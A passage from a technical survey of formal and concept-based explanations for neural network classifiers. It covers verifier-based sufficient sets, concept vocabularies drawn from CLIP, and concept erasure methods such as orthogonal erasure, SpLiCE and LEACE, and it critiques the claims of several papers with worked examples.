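| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.20 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images, and the radius differs between rows, so the growth in explanation size is not due to the network alone. Even so, a reader learns very little from an explanation that fixes 457 of 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, explanations for the seven-layer network fixed 733 features and took 109 minutes per image. These two large networks are also favourable cases, because they were trained to be easy to verify.

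The two convolutional rows rely on a relaxed definition. Under the standard definition, the seven-layer network took about four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph, and the verifier did not find a counterexample for any of the features it kept. De Palma and colleagues therefore let features with an "unknown" result vary in all later calls, as if they had been cleared. This enlarges the box of allowed inputs, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels, 207 then had a counterexample, and the other 249 or so remained unknown. The authors call the result a verifier-optimal explanation and regard the pixels with counterexamples as more important.

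That ranking is less reliable than it appears, because a counterexample found this way may depend on changes to the unknown features. In the breast cancer example, the relaxed run returns {6, 7, 8, 9} and reports a counterexample for feature 8. But the standard run had proved that feature 8 can vary together with features 1 to 5, so {6, 7, 9} is sufficient and the larger set is not minimal. The larger set also violates the first condition of the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier cannot clear any further feature.

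The order in which features are tried matters as much as the verifier's speed. FaVeX starts with the features that leave the largest guaranteed margin when they vary alone, since these are the most likely to be left out of the explanation. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, explanations averaged 852 features with the original VeriX order, 290 with the earlier VeriX+, and 287 with the FaVeX order.

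Verifiers improve every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same method of calculating bounds as FaVeX. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The rules allowed six hours for 18 questions about this classifier, or 20 minutes each. Plain deletion needs one question per input, so explaining one image would take more than five years if each question took the full 20 minutes.

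### Regions instead of fixed values

A sufficient set fixes each of its features at exactly one value. For continuous inputs this is narrow, because the guarantee lapses if a patient's cholesterol differs by one unit. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, replace the list of values with a logical formula φ such that

∀x: φ(x) → κ(x) = c

Every input that satisfies the formula gets the class c, and the formula can relate features to one another. For example, if the strengths in the ship photograph can take any value from 0 to 1, "boat + water > 1.75" is an explanation. It covers a picture with boat and water both at 0.9 and no harbour, which neither {harbour} nor {boat, water} covers.

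Craig interpolation finds these formulas. It starts from two contradictory statements. The first is "the input is this one", and the second is a description of the network combined with "the class is not c". A solver proves the contradiction and extracts from the proof a third statement, the interpolant, which contains only the input features. The first statement implies the interpolant, so the original input satisfies it. The interpolant also contradicts the second statement, so every input that satisfies it has class c.

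This takes a single solver call, however many features there are. For a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 13 calls and 0.08 seconds for an ordinary minimal sufficient set. For a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, it took about ten seconds per image. As the images grew, its running time stayed fairly stable while VeriX's rose steeply, although VeriX scaled better with additional layers.

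The formulas are hard to read, however. A typical one for the heart network contained 51 equations and inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues could shorten some of these formulas to about four, which took 17 seconds per formula. For digits, the formulas contained at least 209 equations and inequalities, and one version of the algorithm produced more than 67,000. Nearly all attempts to shorten the digit formulas ran out of time. Another version returned the original input with all its values fixed. A region is most useful when somebody wants to know how two or three named quantities interact, such as age and cholesterol, and people rarely ask that about two neighbouring pixels.

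### Fewer calls for one chosen rival

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of calls by considering one other class at a time. For a stop sign, a user might choose "60 kph", because that mistake would be far more dangerous than most. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how much a small change in each affects the score of the chosen class. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can all vary by ε without that score overtaking the score for "stop".

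Freeing more pixels can only widen the range of possible outputs, so if one run of pixels fails, every longer run fails too. A binary search can therefore find the longest run that does not fail in about ten calls for 784 pixels. ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on a digit network and 47 on a traffic-sign network, compared with 700 and 1,536 seconds for VeriX.

ViTaX reports the pixels that may change, whereas a sufficient set consists of those that must not. Wang and colleagues nevertheless compare the sizes directly, 121 pixels for ViTaX and 472 for VeriX on the digits, and count the smaller number as better. But VeriX rules out every other class while letting the remaining 312 pixels vary, whereas ViTaX rules out only one class while letting 121 vary and fixing 663. ViTaX does, however, vary the pixels that seemed most likely to cause the mistake.

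The binary search also stops at the first pixel that breaks the guarantee, whereas deletion would fix that pixel and continue to the next one. In the breast cancer example, the binary search would have stopped after feature 5 and never tried feature 8. So the 663 fixed pixels are sufficient against the chosen class but may not be minimal.

Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on larger networks, with up to 694,000 parameters, in about a minute per image, using a solver called CP-Star from the NNV toolbox. In work by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers describe a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique, that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If CP-Star is that method, as its initials suggest, the results for the larger networks are not proofs in the sense used so far.

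### Training a network to name its own sufficient set

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search altogether. In sufficient subset training, the network has a second output, with a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the set S that the network offers as its explanation. During training, every example passes through the network twice, first as it is and then with the features outside S replaced. The training minimises

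L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong class. L_faith is high if the network's output for the altered input differs from its original output, so it pushes S to be sufficient. L_card is the sum of the feature scores and pushes S to be small. The weights λ and ξ balance these terms. The researchers kept λ at 1 and tuned only ξ.

Three masking schemes replace the features outside S, and each lets these free features take a different range of values. Baseline masking inserts fixed values, such as black pixels or a language model's mask symbol. Probabilistic masking draws random values. Robust masking uses an attack to search a small ball around the original input for the values most likely to change the class. The table shows how often the sets remained sufficient when tested with the same kind of masking. IMDB is a collection of film reviews,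 SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Task and masking | Share of features in S | Sufficient in tests | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| Digits, probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36% |
| Digits, baseline | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet, robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |
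| IMDB, baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89% |
| IMDB, probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87% |
| SNLI, baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32% |
| SNLI, probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61% |

The network produces the explanation along with the classification, in a fraction of a millisecond for an ImageNet photograph, whereas methods that searched for a set after training took two to four minutes. But training takes at least twice the usual computation, and more with robust masking. The results are also sensitive to how the penalties are balanced. When the researchers set ξ close to zero on the digits, S ended up containing half of all pixels. They think this was only because the scores start out at random and the cut-off is 0.5.

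None of these sets is proven sufficient. In the robust rows, "sufficient" means that an attack failed to change the class, and a stronger attack might succeed. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against about one in five explanations. The sampling method Anchors did better there, at 88.94%, although its sets contained 20% of the features. The comparison also uses different networks, because the older methods explained ordinary classifiers. This method cannot explain an existing classifier without retraining it, and the explanation would then apply to the new network.

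### A proof about pixels can still say little

On the digits, 1.42% of the features is about 11 pixels, which is a short explanation but not necessarily a clear one. Very small networks are the best place to examine whether short explanations are clear, because the guarantee can be exact there.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, study networks in which each input is 0 or 1 and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron is a logical rule. One of their examples outputs 1 if

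1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

This holds if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or if all three are 1. When A and B are 1 and C is 0, any two of these facts guarantee the output, but no single one does. There are therefore three minimal sufficient explanations, each consisting of two facts.

Shi and colleagues turn every neuron into a small logical circuit, connect the circuits as in the network, and convert the result into a form that a program can query quickly. This removes the need for verifier calls, but converting the combined circuit is hard and can produce a huge circuit. Rounding the weights to whole numbers made converting single neurons fast enough for networks with hundreds of inputs, up from dozens in an earlier version.

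Shi and colleagues applied this method to two networks trained on the same images of handwritten digits. Both were very accurate, but they differed greatly in robustness, which Shi and colleagues define as the smallest number of pixels that must be flipped to change the class. When pixels are binary, this number equals the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. High accuracy therefore does not show whether a classification depends on one pixel or many.

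We also cannot tell from a short proof whether a network has learned what a digit looks like. Suppose that a network of this kind separates white zeros from white ones on a black background, and outputs "zero" exactly when three particular pixels near the centre are black. It could be very accurate, because a zero is hollow and a one usually runs through the middle. For every zero it classifies correctly, those three pixels are the smallest sufficient set, whatever the values of the other 781. The guarantee covers the whole domain, including an entirely black image, which the network would also classify as a zero.

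A person who sees three pixels marked on a patch of empty background will probably not find this a convincing reason. The explanation is correct, and it even reveals a serious flaw, since the network never checks for a ring. But to notice the flaw, the reader has to infer that the middle is empty, because the explanation lists only pixel positions.

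## Choosing the concepts and locating them in the network

"Hollow centre" would be a clearer reason for calling a digit a zero than three pixel positions, but a network has no input for that concept. Before any search over concepts, somebody has to choose a set of concepts and find a vector for each one in the embedding space. The vectors can come from labelled pictures, text, or the network's own activations, which are the numbers it calculates between input and output.

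### Labelled pictures and a linear probe

The directions that TCAV uses are called concept activation vectors, or CAVs. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), describe how to obtain one. For "stripes", a researcher collects pictures with stripes and an equal number without, and runs all of them through the encoder. A linear classifier, known as a probe, then learns weights w and an offset b such that

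w·z + b > 0 if the embedding z comes from a striped picture, and w·z + b < 0 otherwise.

The weights w are the CAV. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, so moving an embedding along w moves it towards the striped side.

Every new concept needs its own set of pictures, so building a vocabulary of hundreds takes a lot of work. People also tend to collect pictures for concepts they already suspect are relevant. Yeh, Kim and colleagues warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that this can introduce confirmation bias into the explanation.

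A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network represents clearly. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose its embeddings have two numbers, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can tell the four apart, because a straight line can cut off any one corner of a square. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the lions and cows. The striped and unstriped groups also have the same average, (0, 0).

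Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, using a classifier whose curved boundary can enclose several separate clusters. In their experiments, regions described the position of concepts more accurately than directions did. However, a region has no single direction, so it provides no strength that an erasure method could set to zero. Canizales and colleagues use directions because they need such a strength.

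### Vectors from words

CLIP removes the need for labelled pictures. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. The embedding of a phrase about harbours can therefore serve as the vector for "harbour", and adding a new word takes only a few runs of the text encoder.

Canizales and colleagues insert each word into nearly 70 caption templates to produce captions such as "a sketch of a harbour", "a dark photo of the harbour" and "a harbour in an image". They then average the embeddings of these captions. The average should retain the harbour, which every caption mentions, while the effects of words like "sketch" and "dark" should largely cancel out.

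CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate cones of the space, a separation called the modality gap, so the average is not yet comparable with an image. Canizales and colleagues measure strength as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the embedding of a harbour photograph were (2, 1, 1), and the text vectors were (1, 2, 1) for "harbour" and (1, 2, −1) for "forest", the photograph would have a strength of 0.83 for "harbour" but also 0.5 for "forest", even though only the third coordinate relates to the scene.

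Canizales and colleagues correct for this by mean-centring. They subtract the average text vector, taken over about 13,000 words, from every concept vector, and the dataset's average image embedding from every picture's embedding. They then scale all the results to length 1. If the averages in the example are (1, 2, 0) for text and (2, 1, 0) for images, the photograph becomes (0, 0, 1), and its strengths become 1 for "harbour" and −1 for "forest".

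Centring also means that a picture has zero strength for a concept when its embedding extends as far in the concept's direction as the average picture's does. The negative strength of "countryside" in a ship photograph therefore means less countryside than average for that dataset. In a dataset of mostly seascapes, a picture with zero strength for "sea" could still show plenty of sea.

### To CLIP's space and back

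These vectors are only directly usable if the classifier is CLIP itself. For other networks, Canizales and colleagues rely on a result from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. A linear map is often enough to turn one model's embedding of a picture into another's. The map consists of a matrix W and an offset d that minimise the average of

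‖W·enc(x) + d − CLIP(x)‖²

over a set of training pictures x, where enc(x) is the classifier's embedding and CLIP(x) is CLIP's. The pictures need no concept labels.

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether words keep their meaning under such a map. When they ranked ImageNet classes by strength for "red food", American lobster ranked first, and the lobster pictures with the lowest strength showed uncooked lobsters. On RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes of animals and objects with labelled attributes, the area under the ROC curve was 0.8. This means that a random picture with an attribute had a higher strength than a random picture without it about 80% of the time. The vectors are therefore related to the words, but they are not reliable for single pictures.

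Moayeri and colleagues needed only the map into CLIP's space. Canizales and colleagues also need a map back, because the classifier's head works only on the classifier's own embeddings. Moayeri and colleagues found that maps from CLIP to other models preserved less accuracy than maps into CLIP, and they attribute this mainly to the relatively small number of dimensions in CLIP's space.

Canizales and colleagues tried two maps from CLIP's space back to the classifier's. The first was the pseudoinverse of W. With it, erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space raised the strength of "wheels" in the classifier's space from 0.93 to 10.6, as measured by a separate probe trained on labelled pictures. The second was a linear map learned from the same pictures in the opposite direction, which they adopted because it avoided such results.

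Even with the learned map, taking an embedding into CLIP's space and back changes it when nothing is erased. The probe's value for "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in ResNet18, a widely used image network, and from 0.99 to 0.44 in VGG19. The value for "wings" in VGG19 rose from almost zero to 0.33. (Canizales and colleagues describe the test pictures as having wings and no horns, but the original values fit pictures with horns and no wings better.) A linear round trip through CLIP's smaller space can preserve at most 512 of the 4,096 independent directions in VGG19's embedding, so an explanation of VGG19 partly describes a compressed copy of that embedding. Canizales and colleagues suggest that a small neural network might do better than a linear map.

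### Directions learned from activations

A researcher can look for directions that recur in the activations instead of starting with words. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables, one listing the directions and the other listing how much of each direction is present in each image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Other methods cluster similar pieces of images.

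These methods need no labels and can find a direction that nobody would have thought to name, such as one for a defect in the training pictures. But somebody still has to decide from examples what each direction represents, and this may be unclear. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, point out that the same factor can highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another.

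Akash and colleagues therefore fix the names first. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, without using the class name. Its phrases for "cat" might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". They draw a small red circle at each point of a grid on the picture, and CLIP measures how similar each circled picture is to each phrase. The results form a table S of locations against phrases. If A is the table of the classifier's activations at the same locations, the method looks for a table W without negative entries such that

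A ≈ S·Wᵀ

This method keeps S fixed and learns only W, whereas ordinary factorisation learns both. Each column of W is therefore the direction that best fits the classifier's activations for one phrase. The classifier does not change. Generating the phrases takes about 15 seconds, and fitting a class then takes 0.03 seconds.

They tested the directions on 500 ImageNet classes. The insertion score is high if adding the most important concepts restores the classifier's performance, and the deletion score is high if removing them reduces it. With S fixed, the insertion score was 0.973 and the deletion score was 0.902. When the method also learned S, they were 0.942 and 0.507, so naming the concepts in advance led to directions that mattered more to the classifier. However, FACE, a method with unnamed concepts, had a higher deletion score, 0.939.

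| Phrases per class | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 |

A longer list of phrases helps, although the deletion score hardly improves after 50. These scores test the directions and not their names, so swapping the names afterwards would not change the scores. The phrases come from what a language model associates with the class. It would probably not propose the stray grey pixels at the edge of a digit, even if the classifier depended on them. The method can drop a proposed phrase that does not fit the activations, but it cannot add a missing one. It ranks concepts by how much they contribute to reconstructing the activations, so finding a minimal set would still require a search.

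### From 13,000 words to a few hundred

Canizales and colleagues start with a general vocabulary of about 13,000 words, the most frequent in the captions of MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They keep only words that also appear in CoreWordNet, a lexicon of words with well-defined meanings, which removes words such as "the" and "in". If the text embeddings of two words have a cosine above 0.9, they drop the less frequent one. They also drop words too similar to the classes, since "ship" would not usefully explain the answer "ship". About 1,500 words remain.

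The 1,500 words are still too many for the search, because each additional concept doubles the number of possible sets. The second cut depends on the classifier. Canizales and colleagues rank the words by their average strength across the dataset, ignoring the sign. They keep the top 200 for VGG19, 300 for ResNet18, and 150 for zero-shot CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with text vectors for the classes.

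To decide where to stop, they erase the whole vocabulary from every image. The size test measures

α = (number of images to which the classifier gives a different class after the erasure) / (number of all images)

If erasing every concept leaves the predicted class unchanged, the head must be using information outside the vocabulary. If the class changes, the image has at least one contrastive set, namely the full list of concepts.

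The results for zero-shot CLIP on RIVAL10 depend on how the researchers erased the concepts. They compared three methods, including LEACE (Belrose et al.).

| Words ranked by | Number of words | Share of images whose class changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 50 | 87.5% with LEACE, under 50% with the other two |
| Average strength | 150 | at least 75% with all three |
| Frequency in captions | 150 | under 37.5% with two of the three |
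| Frequency in captions | 650 | 75% |

Ranking by strength with 150 words therefore works as well as ranking by frequency with 650. With 250 or more words, α was highest, but finding all the explanations could take too long.

A high α is weaker evidence of a good vocabulary than it seems. Erasing 150 independent directions from a 512-dimensional embedding removes a large part of it whatever the directions mean, and choosing the strongest concepts removes as much as possible. Erasing random directions could also change the class of many images. A low α can also mislead, because the head outputs some class even for an embedding with nothing useful left in it. If that class is "deer", every image that the classifier originally labelled "deer" will fail the test however good the vocabulary is.

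### Testing completeness by keeping the concepts

Yeh and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They discard everything except the concept strengths and check whether the class can still be recovered. A small network g learns to turn the strengths back into activations, and the classifier's own head then assigns a class. The completeness score is

η = (best accuracy from concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

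If the classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 82% of the time, the score is (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9.

One missing concept can reduce the score η to zero. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, m concepts are each present or absent with equal probability, and the classifier answers "yes" if an odd number are present. With all m concepts, η is 1. Without the last one, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the others are, so accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, and η is 0.

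The size test would not detect the omission, because α is 0.5 with or without the missing concept. Erasing all m concepts makes the answer "no", which changes the class of the half of the inputs that were "yes". If one concept is missing from the vocabulary, erasing the others changes the class whenever an odd number of them were present, which is also half the time.

Completeness can be high even when the head does not use the concepts. If ships in the data always appear with the sea, g can recover "ship" from "sea" alone, even if the head responds only to the hull. Erasing "sea" could reveal this, because the head could still predict "ship" from the hull. The two tests are best used together.

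Yeh and colleagues also search for directions that maximise completeness while keeping the image patches nearest each direction similar to one another. In a test on artificial images with 15 shapes, only five of which affected the class, people shown these patches identified all five. With ACE, an earlier clustering method, they identified three on average. In film reviews, four learned concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues note that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be using properties that are hard to explain.

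### Minimal relative to a vocabulary

The head from the earlier ship example gives 4 points for a harbour and 2 each for a boat and water, and classifies the image as "ship" if the total is above 3.5. If "water" is missing from the vocabulary, the search can never erase it, so its 2 points always count. {boat} is then a sufficient explanation with 4 points, although it is not sufficient with the full vocabulary. If "harbour" is missing instead, its 4 points preserve the class no matter which other concepts are erased. The empty set is then sufficient, and no contrastive explanation exists.

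If a shorter vocabulary omits a set M of concepts, a set S is sufficient in it exactly when S ∪ M is sufficient in the full vocabulary, because both conditions require the class to stay the same in every setting where the concepts in S and M keep their strengths. Each sufficient explanation therefore depends on the unstated condition that everything outside the vocabulary stays the same.

Contrastive explanations are more stable, as long as erasing one concept does not affect the others. Without "water" in the vocabulary, the only minimal contrastive explanation is {harbour, boat}. Adding "water" produces a second one, {harbour, water}, but the first remains valid and minimal because it involves changing only "harbour" and "boat".

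In a real embedding, however, concept vectors overlap, and a concept in the vocabulary can take the place of a missing one. Suppose the vectors for "bay" and "sea" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The photograph's embedding is exactly the "sea" vector, and the head outputs "ship" if the component along "sea" exceeds 0.5. If "sea" is missing from the vocabulary, erasing "bay" removes the part of the embedding that lies along "bay", which reduces the component along "sea" from 1 to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and changes the class. The search then returns {bay}, a concept the head does not use. If "sea" is in the vocabulary and the erasure method keeps the other concepts at their original strength, erasing "bay" leaves the component along "sea" at 1, so the class stays "ship" and the search returns {sea} instead.

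Canizales and colleagues often find concepts that are correlated with a class without being part of it, such as water in pictures of ships. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies partly on context, which may be right. But their pruning deliberately removes the words closest to each class, so an explanation can represent a direction close to "ship" only through related words. "Water" could appear because the head uses water, or because its vector overlaps with that of a removed word.

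Adding the suspected word to the vocabulary and repeating the search can help to separate these cases. The vocabulary is an input that anyone can change, and Canizales and colleagues suggest specialist lists for tasks such as classifying melanomas. They regard the best choice and number of concepts as an open problem.

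## Erasing concepts from an image's representation

A search over concepts needs a way to erase each one, which means changing the embedding so that the concept's strength becomes zero. The definition used by Canizales and colleagues also requires every other concept in the vocabulary to keep its strength. They concede that real methods often break this condition, because removing one concept also changes the strength of others.

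Sufficient and contrastive sets are both defined by the head's output after erasure, so errors in the erasure method carry over to the explanation. The ship head from the earlier example gives 4 points for a harbour and 2 each for a boat and water, and it needs more than 3.5 points to predict "ship". If erasing "harbour" removes only half its strength, 2 of its points remain, and {boat} looks sufficient although it is not. If erasing "water" also halves the harbour's strength, erasing both boat and water leaves only 2 points, so {harbour} wrongly fails the sufficiency test and {boat, water} wrongly looks contrastive.

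The choice of method would matter less if the head could be retrained. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that all projections that remove the same directions give the same predictions after a linear classifier is retrained on the projected representations without regularisation. An explanation has to keep the head fixed, and two such projections will then typically give different predictions.

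### Orthogonal erasure

Canizales and colleagues propose a method that looks for the embedding r closest to z in which the erased concepts have strength zero and the others keep theirs. Strength here is the dot product of the embedding with the concept vector. Let C be the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, so that Cᵀz lists all the strengths, and let t be the same list with zeros for the erased concepts. The task is to

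minimise ½‖r − z‖² subject to Cᵀr = t.

With a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint, setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r − z + Cλ = 0, so r = z − Cλ.

The correction is therefore a mixture of concept vectors. Putting this r into the constraint gives Cᵀz − Gλ = t, where G = CᵀC contains the dot products between the concept vectors. Solving for λ yields

r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t)

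where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals the ordinary inverse if no concept vector is a combination of the others.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1). Both concepts have strength 2, since 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2. To erase c₁ and keep c₂, t must be (0, 2), so Cᵀz − t = (2, 0). The dot product of the two concept vectors is 0.6, which gives λ = (3.125, −1.875) and

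r = (2, 1) − 3.125·(1, 0) + 1.875·(0.6, 0.8) = (0, 2.5).

The strength of c₁ is now 0, and that of c₂ is 0.8·2.5 = 2, as before. A plain projection would delete the part of z along c₁, giving (0, 1) and reducing the strength of c₂ from 2 to 0.8. If the head outputs "ship" whenever the strength of c₂ is above 1, then {c₁} is contrastive under plain projection but not under orthogonal erasure.

The formula does not quite meet the definition, because Canizales and colleagues define strength as a cosine and the formula preserves dot products. In the example, both results point straight up, so each has a cosine of 0.8 with c₂, down from 0.89. They differ only in length, so a head that compares only directions would give the same output for both. In a real embedding, the parts outside the vocabulary do not change, so the two methods usually produce different directions too.

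Preserving the other strengths requires a large change to the embedding when two concepts are nearly parallel. If c₂ were (0.96, 0.28), its strength in z would be 2.2, and keeping that strength while removing c₁ would require r = (0, 7.86), which is three and a half times as long as z. Sometimes the strengths cannot all be preserved. With a third concept c₃ = (0, 1), no embedding has strengths 0, 2 and 1 for the three concepts, and the formula returns a compromise that meets none of the conditions exactly. The derivation by Canizales and colleagues assumes that the conditions can always be met. A few hundred vectors in CLIP's 512 dimensions need not conflict in this way, but the vectors for groups of related words can come close to doing so.

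### SpLiCE

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild the embedding from a short list of words. Their vocabulary has 15,000 entries, each one or two words long, taken from image captions. SpLiCE gives every entry a weight of zero or more, and chooses the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The first term is small if the weighted sum of concept vectors is close to the embedding. The second is proportional to the total weight, with λ now a fixed number, and it pushes most weights to exactly zero. A picture typically ends up with five to 20 concepts. To erase one, the method sets its weight to zero and adds up the remaining weighted vectors.

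Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces by removing the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear". A zero-shot classifier's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With trained linear classifiers, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

However, a concept's weight differs from its strength. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring the penalty, z is 1.25·c₁ + 1.25·c₂. Dropping c₁ leaves 1.25·c₂, or (0.75, 1), which still points partly along c₁.

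| Method | Embedding after erasing c₁ | Strength of c₁ | Strength of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Orthogonal erasure | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 |
| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

SpLiCE also has no counterpart to negative strengths. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because the opposite of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. But some explanations of ship photographs involve "countryside" with negative strength. SpLiCE usually gives such a concept a weight of zero, so there is nothing to erase.

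The most serious weakness is that the rebuilt embedding is a poor copy of the original. Measured by cosine similarity, embeddings rebuilt from the word vocabulary were often no closer to the originals than those rebuilt from random vectors, although they kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly meaningless noise, but the head still receives a different embedding even when no concept has been erased.

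For VGG19, SpLiCE's rebuilt embedding often received a different class from the original, so even the full list of concepts was not sufficient. Often no image had any explanation, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for both of their VGG19 classifiers. For the other networks, they kept only images for which the full list works as an explanation under all three erasure methods.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts from labelled examples instead of a concept vector. It looks for the smallest change to a collection of embeddings after which no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the embeddings with the concept and those without it have the same average.

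If the loss is convex in the prediction, replacing every embedding with the average of its group never raises a linear classifier's average loss. When the two groups have the same average, this replacement makes all the embeddings identical, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can lower its loss by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

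The formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

where μ is the average embedding. W whitens the data, which means that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the direction that correlates with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, this amounts to

r(z) = z − s(z)·Δ, with s(z) = ΔᵀΣ⁺(z − μ) / ΔᵀΣ⁺Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Every embedding moves along Δ, by an amount that a linear score determines.

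The guarantee concerns averages, so a single picture can keep some of the concept. Suppose μ = (0, 0), Δ = (1, 0), and both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. For z = (2, 1), the score is 2 − 0.5·1 = 1.5, so LEACE gives (0.5, 1). A strength of 0.5 along Δ remains because the second coordinate predicts that much of the first, whether or not the concept is present. Removing it would change the embedding more than the guarantee requires. But under the definition used for explanations, the concept has not been erased from this picture.

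LEACE also needs pictures labelled for each concept, and avoiding that need is the main advantage of taking vectors from words. Canizales and colleagues fitted it on 500 pictures. The covariance matrix of 500 embeddings has rank at most 499, which is less than CLIP's 512 dimensions, so the eraser may fit chance patterns in the sample. The guarantee covers only the pictures used for fitting, and with so few it probably holds poorly for new ones.

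### Three sanity checks

Canizales and colleagues designed three checks of whether edits persist after being mapped into CLIP's space and back. They measured "wings" and "horns" with the separate probes described earlier.

- A concept should have a similar strength after the round trip when nothing is erased.
- Erasing a concept should make it weaker than after the round trip alone.
- Erasing one concept should leave the other roughly unchanged.

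| Network | Probe | Original | Round trip | "Wings" erased | "Horns" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Wings | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | Horns | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | Wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| ResNet18 | Horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | Wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| VGG19 | Horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

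Canizales and colleagues report that all the checks hold. For CLIP and ResNet18, the round trip changed the strengths by 4% to 65%. They report that erasing the other concept changed them by 0.5% to 39%. That range matches the table only if the change is measured from the round-trip value, but their formula measures it from the original value, which gives 20% to 41% for these two networks.

The tolerances describe the results rather than set thresholds that a network could fail. The second check is especially lenient because it requires only a drop. Erasing "horns" reduced the probe's reading by slightly more than a third in every network, so most of the signal remained. Erasing "wings" had the opposite problem in CLIP and ResNet18, pushing a weak reading well below zero. Either the erasure is incomplete, or the word vector and the probe's direction describe somewhat different things. Either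 way, erasing "horns" does not remove everything that a reader would call horns.

VGG19 does worst because of the round trip, not the erasure. Compared with the round trip alone, erasing one concept changed the other by about 1% or less, the best result of the three networks.

### Embeddings the head has never seen

A classification head is trained on embeddings of real images, and an edited embedding may resemble none of them. The predicted class could then change mostly because the input is unusual, not because the concept was erased. Canizales and colleagues accept that erasure moves embeddings slightly out of their original distribution.

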